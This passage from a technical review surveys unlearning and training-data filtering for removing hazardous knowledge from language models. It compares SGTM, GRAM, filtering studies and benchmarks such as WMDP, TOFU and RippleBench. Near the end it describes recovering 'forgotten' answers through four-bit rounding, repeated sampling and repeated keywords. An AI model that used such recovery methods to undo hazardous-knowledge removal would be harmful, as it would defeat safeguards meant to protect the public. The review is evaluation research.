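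Some overlap between unrelated knowledge is hard to avoid. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions gives them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Two people or places can have overlapping directions without being related in meaning, and an update aimed at one then shifts the other.

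A memory with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it stores three facts, each with a direction given by a pair of numbers. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies each of that fact's numbers by the matching weight and adds the results to get a score. A higher score means more confident recall.

| Fact | Direction | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana sings alto | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
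| Ben lives on Mill Lane | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The town clock runs slow | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.6 |

To remove the fact about Ana, the developer subtracts its direction from the weights, which changes them from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The fact about Ben is unharmed, but the clock's score falls by more than half. Further training can't fully repair this, because a score of 0 for Ana requires the first weight to be 0 and a score of 1 for Ben requires the second to be 1, which leaves the clock at 0.6. Giving each fact its own direction would require a third weight.

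Real models show a similar pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning most changed a model's answers to the retained examples that were closest to the forget set in the model's internal representation. It therefore proposes training on those examples more often during unlearning. This could protect facts that a developer would miss if they chose the examples by topic.

### Popular people and places

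An earlier experiment found side effects among facts with no logical connection. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, invented 200 entities and linked them at random through 50 kinds of relation, so no rule could derive one fact from the others. Every entity had a similar number of links in one version, while in the other a few popular entities had far more than the rest, as in the real world.

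The researchers trained small language models on each version until they recalled about 99% of the facts. They then used ROME, which rewrites a single fact by changing the weights in one layer, to make a model answer "deleted" for one fact. They measured how much its accuracy fell across all the facts.

The damage correlated strongly with the number of links the entity had in the version with popular entities (0.75 to 0.99), but only weakly in the even version (0.21 to 0.30). The largest drop in accuracy was 1.13 percentage points and the average was below 0.1, although Takahashi and colleagues call the side effects catastrophic.

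Popularity may also matter because a popular subject has more facts that an edit could disturb. ROME locates a fact mainly by its subject, so it is most likely to disturb other facts about the same subject. Shah and colleagues found that whether popular facts are also harder to remove depends on the unlearning method.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

A direct test of entanglement needs models that learned from the same text but separate what they learned to different degrees. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained such models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using selective gradient masking (SGTM). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed SGTM in *Beyond Data Filtering* as a way to remove knowledge. It is a form of gradient routing, which controls which parameters learn from which text.

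Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters. They trained it on English Wikipedia, about 3.7% of which is biology. Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and hidden units, which process the result. SGTM works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology. Here, this was 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units.
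2. When the text is about biology, run the whole model and calculate the gradients as usual, but update only the reserved part.
3. For a random tenth of the other text, switch off the reserved part while the model reads, and update the rest.
4. For the remaining text, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The second step stops biology text from changing the rest of the model. The third trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part, so the final deletion does little harm elsewhere.

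### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues followed the first four steps but left the reserved part in place to test how well ordinary unlearning methods worked on the resulting models. They trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia. The first used normal training throughout, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps.

To check that this had separated biology from other subjects, the researchers compared the models' internal representations of biology articles with those of other articles. Separation increased with the share of SGTM on all three statistical measures. The biggest increase came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into a more entangled group and a more separated one.

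They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, with more weight on words the model predicts confidently, while training normally on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values.
- RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of biology text and anchors its representation of the retain set.

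The methods received no information about which parameters SGTM had reserved. For each method and model, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds and found the smallest damage to other subjects at each level of forgetting. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the model assigns about a third less probability to the correct next word, on average.

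| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects in the most separated models | Damage to adjacent subjects in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The adjacent subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They were a harder test because they are closest to biology and no method trained on them to preserve them. SGTM had also separated them from biology only about two-thirds as much as it had the unrelated subjects.

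The result for WGA is the clearest, since the two groups of models differed clearly on both kinds of subject. For WDR, the margins of error overlapped. RMU did so little damage to begin with, about a hundredth of WDR's on unrelated subjects, that a fourfold reduction has little practical value. The model with 20% SGTM also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, which doesn't fit the trend.

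The text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. Another likely difference is location, because SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, where an unlearning method could perhaps remove it without changing much else.

The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained a model entirely with SGTM, using the same reserved parameters, and found that normal training could have matched its biology loss before deletion with 85% less computation. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's forgetting from its own starting point, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that every model lost the same amount of knowledge.

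Still, this experiment provides better evidence than earlier studies, which kept the same model and changed the data or the unlearning method. Either change could have affected the damage in other ways. The experiment makes it likely that some collateral damage comes from how a model stores its knowledge, and that a developer can reduce this damage before unlearning begins. It doesn't show how large the benefit would be in a modern model, which may have thousands of times as many parameters.

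### Overlap in image models

The same problem occurs in models that generate images from written prompts. A developer might want such a model to stop drawing horses but still draw donkeys. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that the overlap between these concepts sets a minimum on the damage, whatever method the developer uses.

They treat each concept as a region in the space of the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while generating an image. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's region, from 0 to 1, that other concepts also occupy. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, they estimated κ at 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs.

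Their theorem gives a lower bound on γ, the average distance by which unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and L limits how quickly that probability can change as the activations move. To make the target unlikely, unlearning must move every activation in the target's region by at least (1 − ε)/L. Some of those activations also belong to other concepts, so unlearning alters those concepts too. If κ is above zero, no method can erase the target completely and leave all other concepts' activations unchanged.

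The bound depends on assumptions that the theorem doesn't prove. κ measures how much of the target's region is shared, but the damage depends on how many prompts for other concepts fall in the shared part. A small target could lie entirely inside a much larger neighbouring region, and κ would then be 1 even if few of the neighbour's prompts fell there. The full proof also adds a regularity assumption, so the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Moving an activation doesn't always spoil the image, either.

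The experiments are more persuasive. Across five targets, none of the thirteen methods erased more than 90% of the target images while preserving more than 80% of the images of neighbouring concepts. The table shows three of these methods. Indirect prompts describe a scene without naming the target, such as a jockey at a racetrack when the target is a horse.

| Method | Target erased when named | Target still drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbouring concepts preserved |
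|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | not compared here | 76.4% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |

STEREO's damage also increased with the overlap. It preserved 32% of the neighbours of castles but only 2% of the neighbours of dogs. On average, the neighbours' activations moved about 3.4 times as far for dogs, close to the ratio of 3.3 between the two κ values. But four of the five targets were animals with similar, high values of κ. When the researchers added five targets with a wider spread of κ and averaged over four methods, preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ increased.

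The overlap between the same concepts can vary between models. The estimate for castles was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a later model. That agrees with Wybitul and colleagues' finding that the difficulty depends partly on the model. A developer could estimate the overlap before unlearning and use it to decide which targets are worth removing. Su and colleagues propose a similar check for language models, which would estimate the damage from a forget set before unlearning.

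### Deleting the reserved part

SGTM can also replace unlearning, because its last step deletes the reserved parameters and the knowledge in them. Shilov and colleagues compared it with data filtering, which removes unwanted text before training. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology.

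To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much computation a normally trained model would need to reach the same loss. For example, a compute penalty of 38% means normal training could have produced an equally good model with 38% less computation.

| Subjects | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent to biology | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

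The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the filtered models used the same total computation on less biology text and more text about everything else. SGTM uses computation on biology and then discards the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Shilov and colleagues give its general penalty as 6%.

On biology itself, where a high penalty is the aim, SGTM's penalty was 99% and the two filters' penalties were 95% and 96%. SGTM left the model with about as much biology knowledge as normal training would produce with a hundredth of the computation, while the filters left about as much as it would produce with a twentieth.

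Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the better trade-off because its loss on biology is higher at any given loss on adjacent subjects. But they compare the finished SGTM model with filtered models at earlier stages of training. If a developer trains each model to the end, the weakly filtered one keeps much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry but also slightly more of biology, so the choice depends on how dangerous that remaining biology knowledge is.

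SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Filtering out only the labelled text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

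This happens because the reserved part already contains most of the model's Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part, even though nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients. The proportion of knowledge that leaked into the rest of the model also fell as they increased the model's size from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny by modern standards.

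### Modules that can be switched off

A developer can keep two versions of the model, with and without the reserved part, and give the full version only to people who need it. This is an advantage over deletion propagation, which treats all users alike. The standard form of SGTM is poorly suited to this use because its full model learns so little biology. A version with looser restrictions reduced the full model's penalty on biology from 85% to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

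*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea further with a method called GRAM, which adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject instead of reserving existing parameters. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, when the model trains on virology text, for example, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but only the virology module learns from it.

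The researchers used four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each can be on or off, so a single training run gives 16 versions of the model. At seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering that subject's text out of the training data, with no loss of general performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also reports that GRAM worked better with partly labelled text than a related method that trains add-on modules.

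These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic says that none of its production models uses GRAM, and that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but for the different purpose of removing unwanted behaviour learned in later training.

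### Filtering as deletion at the source

Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent to deleting tuples from a database. The developer deletes documents, then trains the model from scratch, much as a database owner deletes tuples and reruns the query. The unwanted text never changes the parameters, so removing it can't overwrite other knowledge.

The losses come instead from deleting whole documents. By analogy, each document that states a hazardous fact is a witness on its own, so the developer has to delete all of them. A harmless fact in one of those documents survives if enough other documents state it. Common knowledge is therefore fairly safe, while specialized knowledge that appears mainly alongside hazardous material is at risk. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, even the weak filter did some harm to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The analogy is loose, because a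 model may need many repetitions of a fact to learn it and can also combine facts from different documents.

The largest public experiment on filtering hazardous biology is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for at least two terms from a list of words common in hazardous biology. It keeps every document without them, which is more than 90% of the total.
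2. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers hazardous.

This took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strongest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of hazardous biology knowledge. They also resisted efforts to teach them the subject with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology. They tested high-school and college biology separately because such a filter puts that harmless knowledge most at risk.

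But the filter removes much more than it needs to. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for the classifier, so more than half of the documents it flags are not hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that deleting so much text could affect the models in ways that standard tests don't detect. They expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which in database terms amounts to reinserting the deleted tuple.

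### Deleting words instead of documents

Filtering smaller pieces of text should discard less useful material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their classifier marks individual tokens, so the model can still learn from the rest of a document that mentions a disease in passing. They either hid the marked tokens from the model or kept them as context without training the model to predict them.

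They first trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how much text the filters removed, from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did. In deletion propagation terms, token filtering removed the target with a smaller side effect.

The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, normal training would have needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the token-filtered model's medical knowledge, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology and other subjects.

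The experiment also addresses the worry that a model needs to know about a danger to avoid it. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models generalized the refusals better than an unfiltered model did. This is encouraging, but refusing a question on a recognizable subject is easier than noticing a subtle security flaw, one of the examples Barez and colleagues gave.

How quickly a model recovers filtered knowledge depends on the test. *DETER* (2026) also studied medical knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. It needed about 2.1 million tokens when the original training included a signal that pushed it away from medical text. A model may pick up the style of medical papers long before it learns their content,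 which could explain why recovery was so much faster here than on O'Brien and colleagues' questions.

### What developers do now

Many large developers say they filter harmful text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", for its open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and modify. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

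Some filters target material other than hazardous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material. Beam's developers plan to add detection of individual harms.

Anthropic has published one experiment in more detail. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score each pretraining document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with 25% expected from guessing. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy on tests of other subjects did not fall significantly.

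When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main harm was to knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier can do well in tests but fail in use. The classifier that did best on artificial examples needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they used it to double-check documents a smaller model had flagged. The language model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained without any filter.

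How much each team removed may partly explain why this result is more modest than those of O'Brien and colleagues and of Rathi and Radford. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad subjects, but notes that it is expensive at full scale, is prone to errors and can lower the quality of the training text.

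This fits the earlier observation that a large target can be easier to remove than a small one if its boundary matches how the facts are stored. Medicine has its own vocabulary and literature, so a filter can find most of it. A narrow hazardous topic shares its vocabulary, and often its documents, with related harmless science. Separating hazardous from harmless knowledge is even harder where attack and defence rely on the same skills, as in computer security, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question.

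## Do unlearning benchmarks count the losses that matter?

Researchers compare unlearning methods with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers before and after unlearning. The model should no longer be able to answer some of these questions, but it should still get the rest right. Together, the questions correspond to the view in a database, because the score leaves out any loss they don't cover. How much collateral damage a benchmark can detect therefore depends on how its makers chose the questions the model should still get right.

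### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about the most dangerous knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so experts wrote questions about the precursors and components of that knowledge and about closely related topics. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version researchers now use has about 3,700.

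This design resembles deletion propagation because the aim is to block the most dangerous answers by removing knowledge that supports them, while keeping general science. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions that they considered too sensitive to release, and used them to check whether the published questions were a fair substitute. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

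The method they developed, which they first called CUT and later revised and renamed RMU, changes the activations in one layer of the model. As Qian and colleagues write it, RMU minimizes the average of

‖h<sub>new</sub>(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous text x, plus α‖h<sub>new</sub>(y) − h<sub>old</sub>(y)‖² over retained text y

h<sub>old</sub> and h<sub>new</sub> are the activations before and after unlearning, u is a fixed direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for retained text close to their old values. The loss does not protect text outside these two sets.

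Li and colleagues wanted accuracy on their questions to fall to 25%, the level of guessing, without any fall on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They also used MT-Bench, which scores conversation. They reported these results for CUT:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
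| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

Three earlier methods did worse on Zephyr on every measure. The one that removed the most biology knowledge still left biology accuracy at 45.2%, and it lowered MMLU to 53.7%. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

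### TOFU and MUSE

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used invented facts so they would know exactly where the model had learned them. GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers trained models on all 200 authors, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also trained a reference model on only the authors to be kept.

The benchmark measures forgetting with a truth ratio for each question about a removed author: the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded version of the right one. A method passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the unlearned model's truth ratios from those of the reference model. This is like checking a database view against a fresh run of its query on the remaining tuples.

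The model should still be able to answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues use three measures for each of these groups, which gives nine scores between 0 and 1. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which drops steeply if any score is low. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of only 0.3.

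None of the four unlearning methods passed the forgetting test when removing two authors. Some passed when removing more authors, but the models became unusable and often produced gibberish.

*MUSE* (2024) uses longer texts, namely the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Qian and colleagues list its six criteria. Three test whether the model can still recite the forgotten text, whether it can answer questions about that text, and whether an observer can tell that the text was in the training data. The other three are how well the model keeps the rest of its knowledge, how well the method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles repeated requests.

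*MUSE* had GPT-4 write questions whose answers are short phrases copied from an excerpt. These questions test stored facts well, but they don't test what someone could infer from several facts.

The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a model's answer shares, in the same order, with the expected one. It can mark correct answers wrong. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "soccer" when the expected answer is "association football". This scoring error would make the model seem to have lost knowledge it still has, overstating both the removal of knowledge it was meant to forget and the damage to knowledge it was meant to keep.

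All three tests are still in use, which makes it easy to compare new methods with older ones. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tests its method on MUSE and WMDP, using Zephyr-7B for WMDP. But *Position* (2024), whose subtitle calls unlearning benchmarks weak measures of progress, warns that many benchmarks share properties that can make methods look better than they are. A good score on a 2023 model such as Zephyr-7B is also weak evidence about the much larger models that developers now release.

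### How a distant retain set hides damage

Zephyr lost only 1.5 points on MMLU overall after unlearning, but Li and colleagues found that its scores fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets. Its scores in college biology and college computer science held up.

An average over many subjects barely changes when only a few of them suffer large losses. On a test with fifty subjects of equal size, two could each lose 40 points and the average would fall by only 1.6.

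Suppose the choir revoked Ana's access to the budget, then checked for side effects by asking the orchestra's members whether they could still open their files. The orchestra shares no tuples with the choir, so its members would report no problems even if the choir had deleted all of its own tuples.

Dahal and colleagues tested their unlearning method, NEDS, on RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Accuracy on questions about neighbouring facts fell from 90.7% to 57.7%, but on the general tests, factual accuracy rose from 53.5 to 55.3 and the fluency score fell by less than 1%. Someone who saw only the general scores would have concluded that NEDS did almost no damage.

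The distance between the retain set and the forget set also matters when the model trains on the retain set. Li and colleagues collected retain sets on ordinary biology and computing, but their method worked better with Wikitext, which contains encyclopedia articles on many subjects. They chose Wikitext so that training on the retained text wouldn't reteach the model the hazardous knowledge. Maini and colleagues expect text close to the forget set to make a good retain set, because it contains the knowledge most at risk.

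Both arguments are reasonable, since nearby text may support both the harmless answers and the target. But the worry about relearning applies only to training. Asking a finished model questions about virology can't restore the removed knowledge, so a benchmark has no reason to leave those questions out.

### RippleBench: damage by distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a test with questions at every distance from the target. They started from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP:

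1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names the main topic of each question, which gives 584 topics.
2. A search program finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each topic.
3. Claude extracts facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The researchers test a model on these questions before and after unlearning.

The result is 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the closest articles are about other influenza viruses. The common cold virus ranks between 50th and 100th, herd immunity between 250th and 500th, and unrelated articles such as lists of films come after that.

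If U is the share of questions a model answers correctly, the ripple effect at distance x is

R(x) = the average of U(before) − U(after) over all topics at distance x

In database terms, this is the view side effect broken down by distance, as a share of the answers at each distance.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All of them did the most damage near the target, and with most of them accuracy recovered steadily farther from it. Two methods, gradient difference and TAR, caused steep losses at every distance. Gradient difference is a form of gradient ascent with a retain set, and TAR also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. An earlier study had tested the same unlearned models on MMLU and reported minimal losses.

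When training stops also matters. Accuracy fell steadily during unlearning with RMU, but with ELM, which trains a model to behave as if it had never learned the subject, it fell early and then partly recovered. A developer who tested only the finished model would not see this difference.

RippleBench may overestimate the damage at long distances. The methods removed all the hazardous biology at once, but RippleBench measures distance from one topic at a time. An article that ranks 700th for one topic may rank third for another, and its questions then count at both distances. Each question appears at about eight distances on average, so some of the damage recorded far from one topic is damage close to another. Counting each question only at its shortest distance would avoid this.

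The answer key is also uneven, with C correct for 44% of the questions and A for only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues consider this harmless for measuring changes, because every model answers the same questions. But unlearning could change how a model guesses. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would score 44% if it always chose C and 10% if it always chose A.

The researchers also found that the methods lowered accuracy much more on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest topics. They conclude that unlearning suppresses particular wordings and leaves most of the underlying concept intact. That may be right, but the nearby questions cover different facts, taken from general encyclopedia articles. Many of those facts are harmless and should survive unlearning. RippleBench doesn't label which nearby questions are hazardous, so a small drop in accuracy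 on them could mean either incomplete forgetting or little collateral damage.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three more models and found that each method's pattern of damage barely changed. They conclude that the pattern depends on the method, not the model. Most of their evidence comes from ELM, which they ran on all four models. They ran RMU on only two and the other six methods on one. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the damage depended on how a model had learned biology, which suggests that the model also matters.

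### PreUnlearn: predicting the damage

In the experiment described earlier, Su and colleagues used only three distances. Besides the quiz scores, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the rest of the topic and 2.4 times on other topics.

They also tested NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the target words made less likely. With either method, perplexity on the forget set rose to at most 1.65 times its original value.

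The damage varied between forget sets even when the method and its settings stayed the same, so Su and colleagues tried to predict it before unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and another set of texts, they measured 80 features, such as text length, variety of vocabulary and the similarity between the two sets. They then trained three kinds of statistical model to predict how much of the damage would spread from one set to the other.

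The most useful feature was the distance between the average meanings of the two sets, measured with a separate language model. Damage tended to be lower when this distance was greater. On topics left out of the training data, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained 53% to 87% of the variation in damage.

A developer wouldn't know in advance which predictor to trust. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5 7B, one predictor explained 87% of the variation in this test but only 26% on a final held-out topic. The simplest of the three explained 79% and 75%. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well the predictors rank forget sets by risk. For UNDIAL on Llama, the rank correlation is at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another.

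Making these predictions also requires many finished unlearning runs as training data. Su and colleagues used about 90 for each combination of model and method. That could be worthwhile for a developer who expects many removal requests, but probably not for one who plans a single large removal of hazardous knowledge. That developer could still apply the main finding without those runs, by first testing the texts closest in meaning to the forget set.

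### GONE: neighbours without a path to the target

Closeness in meaning doesn't show whether one fact supports another. Dahal and colleagues therefore took the facts for GONE from knowledge graphs, whose links record how things are related. For each fact to remove, they wrote a direct question, paraphrases, a reversed question and questions that take two or three steps to answer. The unlearning method is given only the direct question. If the fact is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, then after unlearning the model should also fail to answer "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?"

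The facts to keep, such as Einstein's birthplace, are about the same subject as the target fact, but Dahal and colleagues chose them to be independent of it. Each uses a different kind of relation from the target, and the team searched the graph to confirm that its answer is more than three links from the target's answer.

In database terms, none of the facts to keep belongs to a short witness for the target, so an ideal deletion would lose none of them, and every loss GONE records should be avoidable. But this choice of facts also excludes the difficult cases, in which a harmless fact helps someone deduce the target and the developer has to choose between keeping that fact and preventing the deduction.

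Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that NEDS does worse when the target and its neighbours are entangled, and they attribute the large loss on RWKU to this. On GONE too, unlearning did more damage to retained facts whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.75 for the closest quarter of retained facts and 0.85 for the most distant quarter.

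GONE's score for retained facts, called locality, is also a ROUGE-L score, so it depends on wording as well as knowledge. The researchers kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could answer, yet the model scored 0.728 before unlearning and 0.938 after NPO. NPO is unlikely to have taught the model anything about those facts. More likely, it changed how the model words its answers.

The forgetting scores need the same caution. Mistral 7B already had a forgetting score of 0.582 on multi-step questions before any unlearning, on a scale where 1 means completely forgotten.

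In another test, Dahal and colleagues substituted random facts for 80% of the neighbours that NEDS protects. Locality didn't fall (0.882 before and 0.894 after). Either it makes little difference which facts NEDS protects, or GONE's retained facts are too far from those neighbours to reveal the difference.

FaithUn, another benchmark, uses facts about 200 famous people and covers one kind of overlap that GONE leaves out. According to Qian and colleagues, it includes 4,671 questions that have the same answer as a forgotten fact but are otherwise unrelated to it. For example, a model that should forget that one actor is French must still know that other people are French. ConceptGuard goes further by using the same concept in its forget and retain sets.

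### The leak-resistant benchmark

Qian and colleagues concentrate on whether the target is really gone. Besides the six logical structures described earlier, they tried three ways to recover forgotten answers without giving the model any new information:

- They let the model choose its words at random, in proportion to their probability, and gave it five attempts at each question.
- They repeated the question's key words in the prompt.
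- They rounded the model's parameters to four bits each, a common way to make a model smaller.

Rounding was especially effective against gradient ascent. On Llama 3.1 8B, it restored 85.7% of the forgotten answers to single-fact questions and 88.5% of those to multi-step questions. The researchers' explanation is that unlearning methods change the parameters only slightly, to protect the rest of the model, and rounding can erase such small changes. A method could therefore do little collateral damage because it hasn't removed much knowledge.

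Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. A model that guesses between two possible answers has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

No method did well on forgetting, resistance to recovery and general ability at once. On Llama, RMU kept 99.2% of the model's reasoning score, but rounding restored 59% of the forgotten single-fact answers. PALU adjusts only the most sensitive words and their most likely alternatives. With PALU, rounding restored 4% of those answers, but the reasoning score fell by half.

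That reasoning score comes from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems on subjects such as arithmetic and logic. It includes no questions about facts close to the target. A model could forget all of those facts and still get its full score, so RMU's 99.2% shows little about collateral damage to knowledge.

### What the scores leave out

The benchmarks use different models, questions and units, so their results can't be ranked on one scale. The table compares what they count.

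| Benchmark | To forget | To keep | Score for damage | Nearest database criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Academic subjects and conversation | Fall in MMLU accuracy and MT-Bench score | View side effect, mostly on distant answers |
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Other invented authors, real authors, world facts | Harmonic mean of nine scores | View side effect, with forgetting checked against a fresh run of the query |
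| MUSE | Books or news articles | Questions about retained text | Word overlap with the right answers | View side effect on stored facts |
| RippleBench | WMDP's hazardous biology | Wikipedia topics at 1,000 distances | Fall in accuracy at each distance | View side effect by distance |
| PreUnlearn | 50 encyclopedia passages | Same topic and other topics | Rise in perplexity | View side effect relative to the amount removed |
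| GONE | One fact and its consequences | Facts with no short path to the target | Word overlap with the right answers | Removal of every witness, plus avoidable side effects |
| Leak-resistant benchmark | Facts, by six kinds of reasoning | General reasoning | Share of the reasoning score kept | Removal of every witness, with no count of other facts lost |

Most of these scores are averages, which can hide losses behind gains. A conjunctive query never gains answers from a deletion, but after unlearning, a language model can correctly answer questions it got wrong before. On one kind of question in the leak-resistant benchmark, an unlearning method raised Llama's accuracy by more than half. If unlearning makes a model lose 15 correct answers on a 100-question test and gain 10 others, its accuracy falls by only 5 points. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many answers stay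 the same, as do Wei and colleagues.

None of these benchmarks reports the least damage any method could have done. A database solver can show that a deletion loses three answers and that three is the minimum. When virology accuracy falls after RMU, nobody knows how much of the fall a better method would have avoided, because some of the lost answers may have depended on hazardous knowledge.

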